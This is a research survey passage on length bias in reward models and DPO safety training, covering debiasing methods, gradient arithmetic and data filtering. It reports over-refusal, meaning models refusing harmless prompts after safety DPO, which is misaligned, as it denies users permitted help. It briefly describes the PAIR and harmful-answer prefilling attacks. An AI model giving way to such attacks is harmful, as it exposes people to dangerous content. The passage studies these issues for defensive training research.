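Many recent methods try to remove length bias during training instead of discarding pairs. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* begins with an ordinary reward model that has a length bias. A small network then receives only the length of each response and learns to predict the reward model's score. The resulting curve rises almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens and then flattens, sometimes falling slightly. In the last stage, the reward model trains on the usual preference loss plus a penalty for agreeing with the curve:

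$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + |\rho(r, \hat r)|,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss, $\rho$ is the correlation, $r$ is the reward model's score and $\hat r$ is the score that the small network predicts from length. The two networks take turns training, so the curve keeps up with changes in the reward model.

The method made accuracy depend much less on which response was longer. With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the ordinary reward model was right on 80.9% of pairs with a longer chosen response but only 47.6% of pairs with a longer rejected response. After debiasing, the figures were 69.1% and 66.4%, and overall accuracy rose slightly, from 66.4% to 67.3%. With a Qwen model, the difference between the two groups fell from 24 percentage points to 8, and overall accuracy dropped by 0.4 points.

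The training pairs came from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, but the study gives no separate result for safety. This is a serious gap because the small network does not take the prompt as input and fits a single curve for all prompts. Opposite length preferences on ordinary and harmful prompts could cancel out in that curve, and the penalty would then leave both largely in place.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues use a causal regularizer, an extra penalty meant to keep length alone from changing the score. They sort responses into bins by length and penalize differences in score distributions between every pair of bins. In their test on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, stronger penalties led the reward model to rank shorter responses higher. Language models trained on these rewards also did better than those trained with a simple length penalty.

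Applying this penalty to all responses together could do harm on safety data. If most short responses are refusals and most long ones are harmful, the reward model would have to score safe and harmful responses more similarly to make the bins look alike. A second version of the method applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses, so refusals can keep their higher scores while length stops affecting scores within each group. That version looks better suited to safety pairs, although the length experiment did not include any.

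A related experiment suggests that how the penalty is applied matters when a cue closely follows the labels. Wang, Zhao and colleagues put the phrase "Yes, you are right." in front of the chosen response in 80% of pairs and the rejected response in the other 20%. A language model trained with an ordinary reward model used the phrase in all 50 sampled responses to 93% of test prompts. Applying the penalty to all responses together lowered this share to 63%, and applying it separately to chosen and rejected responses lowered it to 20%.

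Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, took response pairs from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations with human-written responses, and replaced each prompt with an empty or unrelated one. Their reward models ranked at least 85% of the pairs the same way as before, and accuracy hardly fell. One Qwen model's accuracy was 63.9% with the real prompts, 64.1% with empty ones and 64.4% with unrelated ones. The rankings must therefore have depended mainly on the responses. The reward scores also rose strongly with response length.

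Their method keeps the response fixed and varies the prompt. For a chosen response of 200 words, the reward model learns to give a higher score when the prompt sets no length limit than when it sets a limit of 100 words. For a rejected response, the model learns to give a higher score when the prompt includes a limit that the response meets. Each comparison contains the same response twice, so the model cannot rely on a preference for long or short responses and has to relate the length to the request.

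The prompt replacement check would also be useful on safety data. A reward model should score a helpful answer above a refusal when the harmful prompt is replaced by a harmless one that the answer fits. If the refusal still scores higher, the model is responding to some feature of the refusal, such as its length or apology, regardless of whether the request was harmful.

Other methods change the reward model's internal representation or its training examples. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates features that should affect the reward from those that should not. Its scores varied little with length on math problems. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) tested length bias on helpfulness data by comparing rewrites with the same content but different lengths. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal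 Rubrics* (2025) adds examples that differ in a relevant quality and tied pairs that differ only in irrelevant features. It improved response selection on several benchmarks, including WildGuardTest, a set of safety prompts.

### Newer reward models can penalize length

Some current reward models no longer favor long responses, and several favor short ones. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on grade-school math problems, where they could change the length of an answer without changing its correctness. Each problem had three answers: an incorrect one (184 words on average), a concise correct one (171 words) and a verbose correct one (477 words). A reward model with no length bias should choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose.

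The oldest of the five reward models, based on the DeBERTa language model, performed at chance when the answers were similar in length but often scored the correct answer higher when it was verbose. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was verbose, sometimes scoring a concise wrong answer above it. Their developers had trained them on data curated to remove the preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. On safety data, the same mistake would mean scoring a short harmful answer above a long, careful safe one, though the study did not test this.

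One of the newer reward models penalized extra length when correctness stayed the same, but the simple correlation between length and score would not have shown this. Across the varied responses in RewardBench 2, a later version of the RewardBench test set, the correlation was 0.27, a positive value that might suggest a mild preference for long responses.

Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining. They found the direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates verbose correct answers from concise ones and removed that component before the model computed its final score. For the DeBERTa model, the correlation on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five reward models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. In a separate test with 64 responses to each general prompt, the average strength of the correlation within a prompt fell from 0.10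 to 0.04. The initial 0.10 is far below the 0.55–0.72 that Singhal and colleagues reported, but the prompts and sampling methods differ.

### Results on safety data

Training on pairs with unmatched surface features can shift scores on harmful responses, though the clearest example involves hedging. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) matched length and the number of hedging words, such as "perhaps", in the harmful data it used to train reward models. It did not match them in a control dataset of polite and sound answers, where the polite responses were 29% longer and had 37% more hedging words.

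Before training on the control data, the reward model's preferences already had a correlation of 0.34 with length on preference pairs. The training raised their correlation with hedging from 0.07 to 0.26. The trained model preferred the harmful response in 9.5% of test pairs, and the study suggests this may be because the harmful responses contained more hedging. Matching length alone would not have removed the hedging cue.

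Removing a preference for elaborate responses can also damage safety behavior. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) estimated how changing each training pair's weight would affect a reward model's performance on *RM-Bench*. They then retrained a Gemma 2 reward model with weights chosen to improve the "hard" comparisons at the expense of the "easy" ones. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the hard comparisons and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easy ones, while the overall score barely changed.

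However, accuracy collapsed on harmless prompts that look harmful, so training a language model on these scores could increase over-refusal. The overall score stayed steady, which hid the collapse. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced most of it to a small class of training pairs and confirmed this by changing how those pairs entered training. They then set separate targets for each kind of prompt, which reduced the gain on the hard comparisons from 14.2 to 10.2 percentage points but raised the overall score by 1.7 points.

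The table lists the data behind each length result and any use of safety data.

| Study | Data for the length result | Use of safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues | Three helpfulness datasets and Anthropic's harmlessness data | One correlation, with no change to the lengths |
| *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* | Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | No separate safety result |
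| Wang, Zhao and colleagues | Alpaca | None in the length test |
| Cai and colleagues | OpenAssistant | None in the prompt replacement check |
| *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* | Math problems | None in the length test |
| *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* | Helpfulness pairs | Overall safety accuracy on RewardBench |
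| *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* | Not a dedicated length test | Choosing among responses to safety prompts |
| Fein and colleagues | Math problems and general prompts | Safety prompts within the RewardBench 2 average |
| Zheng and colleagues | Not a length test | Five kinds of response, not matched for length |
| *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* | Preference pairs | Harmful training data matched for length |
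| Wang, Donoway and Murfet | *RM-Bench*, with length and formatting combined | Harmful prompts and harmless ones that look harmful |

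## How response length enters direct preference optimization

DPO's loss contains an implicit score for each response, rather than using a separate reward model whose scores a developer could compare with length. The implicit score is a sum over tokens, so a long response can change the loss more than a short one. In safety data, the long response is usually the harmful one.

### The DPO loss

Reinforcement learning from preferences aims for a high reward, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that for any reward $r$, the model that best meets this aim satisfies

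$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to response $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability under the reference model, a fixed copy from before training. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. Write $\Lambda(y)$ for the remaining logarithm, the log-ratio of response $y$. The loss then applies directly to the language model:

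$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \beta\,\big[\Lambda(y_w) - \Lambda(y_l)\big].$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the weights being trained, $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over all pairs, and $m$ for the margin between the two responses. Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so every pair has a margin of zero and a loss of 0.69, regardless of how long the responses are.

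Each step moves the weights in the direction

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ starts at 0.5 and approaches zero as the margin grows, so a pair that the model already ranks by a wide margin has little further effect. The factor is the same for both responses.

### A 20-token refusal and a 200-token harmful answer

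The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log-ratio is a sum:

$$\Lambda(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$.

Suppose the chosen refusal has 20 tokens, the rejected harmful answer has 200, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Suppose also that training raises the log-ratio of each refusal token by 0.05 and lowers that of each harmful-answer token by 0.05, which changes each token's probability by about 5%. The refusal adds $0.1 \times 20 \times 0.05 = 0.1$ to the margin, and the harmful answer adds $0.1 \times 200 \times 0.05 = 1.0$. About 91% of the 1.1 margin comes from making the harmful answer less likely. If both responses had 100 tokens, each would add 0.5.

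In practice, tokens shift by different amounts. A stock refusal may have little room to become more likely, because no probability can exceed 1. If the reference model gives each of the 20 refusal tokens a probability of 0.9, the refusal can add at most 0.21 to the margin, while the harmful answer's contribution has no upper limit. The imbalance could therefore be larger than in the example. But training could also lower the probability of a harmful answer mainly through its opening words, in which case the answer's length would hardly matter. A drop of 10 in the log-probability of the first token has the same effect on the margin as a drop of 0.05 in each of 200 tokens.

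Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, point out that longer responses receive larger gradient updates under DPO and can dominate training. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, make the stronger claim that the derivatives of the loss with respect to the probabilities of the two whole responses differ by a factor of $\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$. If every token had a probability of 0.5, the derivatives for the 20-token and 200-token responses would differ by a factor of $2^{180}$.

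That factor exaggerates the effect of length. Training adjusts the model's weights, so the chain rule multiplies each derivative by the response's probability, which cancels the factor. The result is the gradient above, with equal weight on both responses and ten times as many token terms for the longer one.

### Whether the model learns to avoid long text

If most of the margin comes from making long, detailed answers less likely, the model may learn to avoid long or detailed text while learning little about harm. This hypothesis predicts short harmful answers to some harmful requests and curt replies to harmless ones. A developer could check both predictions by comparing response lengths on both kinds of prompt before and after training.

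DPO on helpfulness data can change response length. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) reports that the Tülu 2 models generally gave longer answers after DPO. Liu, Bai and colleagues trained six models on UltraFeedback, and the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B's average answer on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 general questions, grew from 326 tokens to 393. Short chosen responses could plausibly make a model terse, but they won't necessarily do so. Making one long answer less likely doesn't determine which other answers become more likely, and some of those may also be long.

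In one experiment, they reduced the influence of the extra tokens in longer responses, first only in chosen responses and then only in rejected ones. If training against long rejected responses made the model terse, weakening that training signal should have lengthened its answers. Instead, when they treated only the rejected responses, the average answer fell from 393 tokens to 351, almost the same as when they treated only the chosen ones. This counts against a simple version of the hypothesis, although the result comes from one model and from helpfulness data.

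Evidence from safety data is less direct. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained eight models with DPO on pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF after ordinary instruction fine-tuning. The table gives the range across the eight models.

| Measure | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| ASR on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests | 35.6–44.1% | 2.3–7.0% |
| Over-refusal on XSTest | 2.7–6.7% | 13.6–37.4% |
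| Over-refusal on OR-Bench, another set of harmless prompts | 1.5–2.4% | 11.1–45.4% |

If the models had switched to short harmful answers, the attack success rate should have stayed higher, provided the judge recognized such answers as harmful. The rise in over-refusal fits the hypothesis, but it would also occur if the models had learned to refuse any prompt containing alarming words. Helpfulness scores on general prompts fell for all eight models, which could be due to curt replies, needless refusals or poor writing. The study doesn't report response lengths, so these explanations remain open.

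Its sample responses show that a needless refusal can be long. When asked how to create a harmless virtual virus for educational purposes, the DPO-trained Mistral model refused in 86 words, repeating the same two sentences before suggesting educational websites. A model trained with SafeDPO, a variant that uses extra safety labels, refused in 19 words. One prompt doesn't establish a pattern, but an aversion to long text doesn't easily explain the longer refusal.

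### Length-normalized DPO

Dividing each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response removes the advantage that a long response has in the sum. The margin becomes

$$m_{\text{norm}} = \beta\left[\frac{\Lambda(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\Lambda(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right].$$

In the example, the average token shift is 0.05 for both responses, so each contributes half of the margin. But with $\beta$ still at 0.1, each adds only 0.005 to the margin, and the loss barely changes. Length-normalized DPO therefore needs a larger $\beta$. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) uses 5 in one of its setups. At that value, each response adds 0.25, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47.

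Normalizing by length gives the two responses equal weight, so each refusal token now has ten times the weight of a token in the harmful response. The refusal tokens include the stock apology and the marker that ends the response, so normalization could strengthen whatever the model learns from them. The chosen response is also still the shorter one, so a model can still lower the loss by learning to stop early. Removing this length cue requires changing the pairs, for example by filtering them by length.

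Meng and colleagues tested the normalized loss on two versions of the UltraFeedback helpfulness data, using the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers. On the original pairs, which have a strong length bias, normalization raised the win rate from 15.1% to 21.0%. On pairs that the trained model had generated itself, in which the chosen and rejected responses had similar lengths, it lowered the win rate from 26.8% to 21.7%. Normalization may therefore be worth trying on safety pairs with a large length gap, but it may be harmful once a developer has matched the lengths. Different starting models could explain part of the difference between the two results.

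*Tulu 3* (2024) compares DPO, SimPO and length-normalized DPO on UltraFeedback. Only length-normalized DPO beat the starting checkpoint overall, and it was used to train the final Tülu 3 models. This shows that the method works in a large training pipeline, but the comparison did not use a safety preference dataset.

### SimPO and length-desensitized DPO

SimPO also averages over tokens but drops the reference model and adds a target margin $\gamma$:

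$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right].$$

With $\beta = 2$, which is within the range Meng and colleagues recommend, the refusal and the harmful answer in the example each add 0.1. Without a reference model, the two responses need not start with equal rewards. A stock refusal whose tokens are already very likely starts with a higher reward, so the pair has less influence on training.

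On held-out helpfulness data, the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.34 for SimPO and 0.59 for DPO. Removing SimPO's division by length raised its correlation to 0.82. These correlations poorly predict how much a model writes, since DPO had a higher correlation than SimPO but its answers were about as long or slightly shorter.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared DPO and SimPO on safety data in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained three models with each method on 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and ran four safety tests on each model. DPO gave a higher share of safe responses in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The largest difference was for a Mistral model under PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt. The Mistral model responded safely to 72% of the prompts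 after DPO and 12% after SimPO, compared with 32% before training.

Those results don't support the idea that averaging over tokens makes safety training work better. They also don't isolate the effect of averaging, because SimPO also drops the reference model and adds a target margin. The PAIR test used only 50 prompts. Zhao, Wang and colleagues also used the same learning rate for every method on a given model, although Meng and colleagues found that the best rate differs between methods and greatly affects the results.

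Length-desensitized DPO, or LD-DPO, keeps the sum but discounts the part of the longer response that extends beyond the shorter one. If $\ell$ is the length of the shorter response, Liu, Bai and colleagues replace the log-probability of each response with

$$\log\hat\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) + \alpha\sum_{t=\ell+1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}), \qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

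Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 ignores the extra tokens. The best value for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B was 0.5. At that setting, the average AlpacaEval 2 answer was 308 tokens long, compared with 393 for DPO, and the adjusted win rate rose from 40.2% to 44.0%. The best values for two other chat models were 0.3 and 0.6, so $\alpha$ needs tuning for each model.

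The table applies each method to the same example. For LD-DPO, it assumes the same discount for the reference model's log-probabilities.

| Method | Added by the refusal | Added by the harmful answer | Share from the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.10 | 1.00 | 91% |
| Length-normalized DPO, $\beta=5$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| SimPO, $\beta=2$ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50% |
| LD-DPO, $\beta=0.1$, $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.10 | 0.55 | 85% |
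| LD-DPO, $\beta=0.1$, $\alpha=0$ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50% |

At $\alpha=0.5$, the harmful answer still dominates. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 balances the two responses, but the loss then covers only the first 20 tokens of the harmful answer. Those tokens may be a cheerful introduction that comes before the dangerous instructions.

Some length corrections would make the imbalance in safety data worse. R-DPO, which Park and colleagues designed to stop DPO from producing long answers, adds $\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)$ to the margin, where $\alpha$ is a separate constant. With $\alpha=0.05$, the value Liu, Bai and colleagues used, the example pair starts at a margin of −9 instead of zero. Its weight in training is then close to 1 instead of 0.5 and stays high for much longer. R-DPO therefore gives extra weight to pairs with a short chosen response, which could train the model to respond briefly to harmful prompts.

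### Unequal learning from the two responses

Factors other than length may also lead DPO to learn more from the harmful answer than from the refusal. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) analyzed the gradient for a safe and a harmful response and found that the part favoring the safe response shrinks as soon as the margin between the two starts to grow. DPO rewards a difference between the two responses, so training on a pair can nearly stop while the refusal is still unlikely.

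Their analysis treats each response as a single token, but length could make the problem worse. Suppose the refusal doesn't change and the probability of each token in a 200-token harmful answer falls by 22%, a drop of 0.25 in log probability. The margin reaches 5, and the pair's weight drops from 0.5 to less than 0.01. With a 20-token harmful answer, the same change per token gives a margin of only 0.5 and a weight of 0.38, so training would continue to reinforce the refusal. Wang and colleagues saw the loss collapse quickly on some of their data mixtures, although a fast drop can have causes other than length.

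The refusal can even become less likely during training. If its log-ratio falls by 1 and the harmful answer's falls by 12, the margin is 1.1, the same as in the original example. Cherednichenko and Klypa found that the likelihood of chosen responses fell markedly when they trained a Gemma 2 model with DPO. The lost probability may go to responses that appear in no pair, and the DPO loss does not ensure that those are safe.

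Zhao, Cai and colleagues propose DOOR, which separates learning to refuse from unlearning the harmful answer. It trains the refusal with the ordinary next-token loss, so training keeps raising the refusal's probability even when the harmful answer becomes unlikely. A second term lowers the probability of the harmful answer. They also train the model to refuse after the first few tokens of a harmful answer. In tests where an attacker supplied the first 3 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, DOOR kept the ASR low for both models they trained.

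Zhao, Wang and colleagues also find unequal learning but correct it differently. They note that safe responses may be brief and unsafe ones detailed, then estimate how strongly the model associates each response with its prompt. The estimate compares the model's average uncertainty per token with and without the prompt, so it does not measure length. On harmful prompts, the association tended to be stronger for the safe response. They split the training pairs in half by how much the association differed between the two responses. DPO on the half with smaller differences gave somewhat safer models, even though the half with larger differences produced larger margins during training.

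Their method, B-DPO, gives less weight to the response with the stronger association, which on most harmful prompts is the refusal, and more weight to the other. If the association were 20% stronger for the refusal in the example, the harmful answer's share of the margin would rise from 91% to about 93%. Safety still improved on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, where the share of safe responses from a Qwen 2 model rose from 84.0% with DPO to 92.0% with B-DPO.

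This is modest evidence against treating the harmful answer's large share of the margin as a fault in itself, because the new weights alone raised the score by only 1.3 points. Most of the gain appeared when Zhao, Wang and colleagues also rescaled the loss to keep the overall strength of training steady, and half of their pairs had harmless prompts.

### Over-refusal and a hidden length effect in Suan

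Cherednichenko and Klypa designed a method, Suan, to reduce over-refusal. It has one term that favors the chosen response and another that keeps the likelihoods of both responses near their starting values. Across the eight models, over-refusal on OR-Bench was 3.3–5.0% with Suan and 11.1–45.4% with DPO. But ASR on HarmBench was higher with Suan, at 8.2–14.6% compared with 2.3–7.0% with DPO. They attribute the lower over-refusal to less training on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

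Length may help decide which pairs those are. The preference term in *Suan* weights each pair by

$$\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\tau\big),$$

with $\tau=1$ in the main experiments. These are total log-probabilities, with no reference model and no division by length. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the 20-token refusal has a log-probability of about −14 and the 200-token harmful answer about −139. The weight is effectively zero before training begins, so the preference term ignores the pair. With the lengths reversed, the weight is close to 1.

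Suan may therefore partly filter pairs by length, learning mostly from those in which the safe response is at least as long as the harmful one. One-line refusals would then contribute little, which could explain some of Suan's lower over-refusal. Plotting each pair's weight against its length gap would show how strong the effect is, and training DPO without the pairs Suan gives little weight would show how much of Suan's advantage comes from it.

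## Ways to match lengths and what each one changes

Length-normalized DPO leaves the length cue in the data, so a developer who wants to remove it has to change the preference pairs. The developer can delete pairs until the chosen and rejected responses are closer in length, or keep the pairs and change the responses. Both approaches change more than length, and in safety data they often change the number of plain refusals in the training set.

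### Deleting pairs

To illustrate the side effects, suppose 1,000 pairs on harmful prompts fall into four groups. A plain refusal here is a sentence or two with no explanation.

| Pairs | Chosen response | Rejected response | Length gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | Plain refusal, 20 tokens | Long harmful answer, 200 tokens | −180 | 10 |
| 200 | Explained refusal, 150 tokens | Long harmful answer, 200 tokens | −50 | 1.3 |
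| 100 | Plain refusal, 20 tokens | Short harmful answer, 60 tokens | −40 | 3 |
| 100 | Long safe answer, 250 tokens | Short harmful answer, 70 tokens | +180 | 3.6 |

A developer can delete pairs whose responses differ in length by more than a set number of tokens, or pairs whose ratio of longer to shorter response exceeds a set limit. A 20-token refusal and a 200-token harmful answer differ by 180 tokens and have a ratio of 10, so a 100-token cap on the difference and a ratio limit of 1.5 would each delete the pair. In this dataset, the 100-token cap removes 600 of the 700 plain refusals, and the ratio limit removes all 700.

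A developer can equalize the two average lengths by deleting pairs with large length gaps in the more common direction. Here that means deleting 578 of the 600 pairs in the largest group. Wang and colleagues matched the average lengths in their safety dataset but don't describe how.

Singhal and colleagues balanced lengths by subsampling pairs until the gaps were symmetric. They sorted the gaps into bins with a width of 10 and discarded pairs until each bin held as many as the bin for the opposite gap. In the made-up dataset, this method keeps 100 pairs at −180 to match the 100 at +180. It discards all the pairs at −50 and −40 because they have no counterparts.

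| Procedure | Pairs left | Plain refusals among chosen responses | Mean gap | Accuracy of "the shorter response is chosen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 70% | −104 | 90% |
| Equal means | 422 | 29% | 0 | 76% |
| 100-token cap | 300 | 33% | −47 | 100% |
| Ratio limit of 1.5 | 200 | 0% | −50 | 100% |
| Symmetric gaps | 200 | 50% | 0 | 50% |

The cap and the ratio limit make the length-only rule more accurate. Both filters remove pairs with a large length gap, whichever response is longer. In this dataset, whenever the safe response was longer than the harmful one, it was much longer, so the filters removed those pairs. A reward model could still tell the remaining safe and harmful responses apart by counting tokens, although a smaller gap may be harder to learn from.

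These filters do more to reduce the imbalance in DPO, where the longer response contributes more to the margin. The longer response has 91% of the pair's tokens at a length ratio of 10, and 60% at a ratio of 1.5.

Equalizing the mean lengths leaves the rule's accuracy at 76%, the same weakness as in the earlier four-pair example. Making the length gaps symmetric lowers it to 50%, but a slightly more complex rule, picking the response whose length is further from 135 tokens, is still right every time. This is because the remaining chosen responses have 20 or 250 tokens and the rejected ones have 200 or 70.

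A stricter version matches both lengths instead of just the gap. For each pair with a 20-token chosen response and a 200-token rejected one, the developer keeps another with a 200-token chosen response and a 20-token rejected one. No rule based on length alone can then beat chance. This is hard to achieve with safety data, which would need many short harmful answers paired with long safe ones. The made-up dataset contains no such matches, so this version would delete all of it. Even the looser balancing by Singhal and colleagues made their reward models less accurate.

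A cap on the length gap and a limit on the length ratio also treat short and long responses differently. A 100-token cap keeps a pair with 20 and 110 tokens, although one response is more than five times as long as the other, but deletes a pair with 1,000 and 1,150. The cap therefore tends to keep more pairs from prompts with short answers. A ratio limit of 1.5 deletes a pair with 20 and 31 tokens but keeps one with 1,000 and 1,450. The cap also depends on the tokenizer, because if one tokenizer splits all text into twice as many tokens as another, every gap doubles while the ratios stay the same.

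Because filtering removes some refusals, any later change in the attack success rate (ASR) is hard to interpret. If the ASR rises, the cause may be that the model had relied on length and lost a useful cue, or that it was trained on fewer refusals. The same two explanations apply if over-refusal falls.

On harmless prompts, the filters can have the opposite effect. When the rejected response is a needless 20-token refusal and the chosen response is a helpful 300-token answer, both filters delete the pair. The remaining data has fewer examples that discourage needless refusals, so a model trained on it could over-refuse more often.

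### Changing the responses

Truncation keeps every pair but discards the ends of responses. Cutting the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one removes the length gap. For the 20-token refusal, that leaves the whole refusal and the first 20 tokens of the harmful answer. If the refusal keeps its end-of-response marker and the truncated answer has none, the marker identifies the chosen response.

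Cutting both responses by the same proportion doesn't match their lengths. A 50% cut turns the 20 and 200 tokens into 10 and 100, which halves the gap but leaves the ratio and the length-only rule unchanged. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) truncated preference data this way and trained reward models based on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. The table gives the models' accuracy on the safety portion of RewardBench, which shows how much a reward model can learn from the openings alone.

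| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork preferences | 82.2% | 80.7% | 79.5% | 81.6% | 80.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 74.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% | 73.8% | 67.6% |
| RLHFlow preferences | 67.3% | 66.2% | 64.4% | 59.9% | 60.8% |
| SHP, with human-written responses | 79.1% | 80.5% | 78.3% | 77.0% | 75.9% |

Discarding half of every response changed safety accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points. The openings must therefore contain most of what these reward models use to rank safety pairs. In a refusal, the opening is often a stock apology. Truncating responses to equal lengths would remove the length cue but keep the apology, which would then make up a larger part of the remaining text.

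Qi and colleagues also trained a Llama 3.1 model with DPO on the truncated Skywork data. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 21.5% before training, 24.9% after training on full responses, 25.2% on the first half and 21.1% on the first quarter. They did not test the model against attacks. They warn that training on truncated data produces shallow alignment, which improves benchmark scores but may take the model further from human values. A model trained on truncated safety data could learn to open with a refusal but get no training against the later parts of a harmful answer. An attacker could then bypass the refusal by supplying the first few words of the harmful answer.

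Another approach is to rewrite one response to a target length, such as the length of the other response. The developer asks a language model to expand or shorten the text, and tries again if the result misses the target by more than a set tolerance. A judge then has to check that the label still holds.

Expanding a 20-token refusal to 200 tokens means adding reasons, alternatives or padding. This removes the plain refusal from the data, as filtering does, and the trained model may start to give long refusals. Shortening the harmful answer to 20 tokens keeps the refusal intact but removes most of the instructions that made the answer harmful, so the two responses differ less in safety.

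Rewriting only one side also adds a new cue, because the rewriting model's style then appears mostly in chosen or mostly in rejected responses. Using the same model to rewrite both responses, even when they are already the right length, reduces this problem. Expanding the refusal in some pairs and shortening the harmful answer in others would preserve some plain refusals and some detailed harmful answers.

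The last option is to regenerate both responses under one length instruction. The developer asks a single model to answer each prompt in about 100 words, samples several responses and has a judge pick a safe one and a harmful one. The developer should remove the length instruction from the prompt before training, or the model may associate what it learns with that instruction. This procedure also removes differences in authorship, which is useful for building a dataset but makes an experiment harder to interpret, since a change in ASR could come from the new source of the responses rather than their length.

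Models don't follow length instructions exactly. A safety-trained model may give a one-line refusal whatever length the developer requests, and it may also produce few harmful answers. The developer therefore has to measure the lengths again and will probably still need to delete some pairs.

Even when candidate responses have similar lengths, the choice of which ones to pair can reintroduce a length gap. *Diverse, not Short* (2025), which aims to make responses more varied, reports that in 200,000 unfiltered pairs, the chosen response was on average 0.7 words shorter than the rejected one. In pairs produced by DivPO, an earlier method that selects for variety without controlling length, it was 49.9 words shorter.

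*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) describes a method that keeps the hardest 10% of a preference dataset, as ranked by a DPO-based measure. The selected responses were much longer than the dataset's average.

### Length control in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a full training pipeline that caps the length gap between chosen and rejected responses. Olmo 3 is a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, and the developers used the cap for the Instruct versions, which answer without a long reasoning trace. They wanted shorter answers, so they used the cap to correct a bias towards long chosen responses. Safety pairs with plain refusals usually have the opposite bias, towards short chosen responses.

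The preference data came mainly from two sources. For the heuristic pairs, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model wrote the chosen response and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected response. For the judged pairs, GPT-4.1 scored responses from several models, always including weak ones, and the lowest-scoring response became the rejected one. Before filtering, the 80th percentile of the token difference was 538 for the judged pairs and 564 for the heuristic pairs. The chosen response was therefore at least that much longer in a fifth of each kind of pair, and capping the difference at 100 tokens across all the data would have removed at least those pairs.

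Ettinger and colleagues applied the 100-token cap to the chat and multi-turn subsets. They don't mention applying it to the safety subset, which they list separately. That subset has 26,671 of the 259,922 DPO prompts (about 10%), drawn from CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. The safety pairs therefore probably kept their original lengths, and any plain refusals among them would have stayed in the data.

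The developers tried several cutoffs and picked the best checkpoint for each. They chose the final DPO model by reading responses and weighing scores against response length. Length control lowered benchmark scores after DPO, particularly on math tests such as AIME and MATH, where longer answers help. In internal comparisons, people almost always preferred the shorter model.

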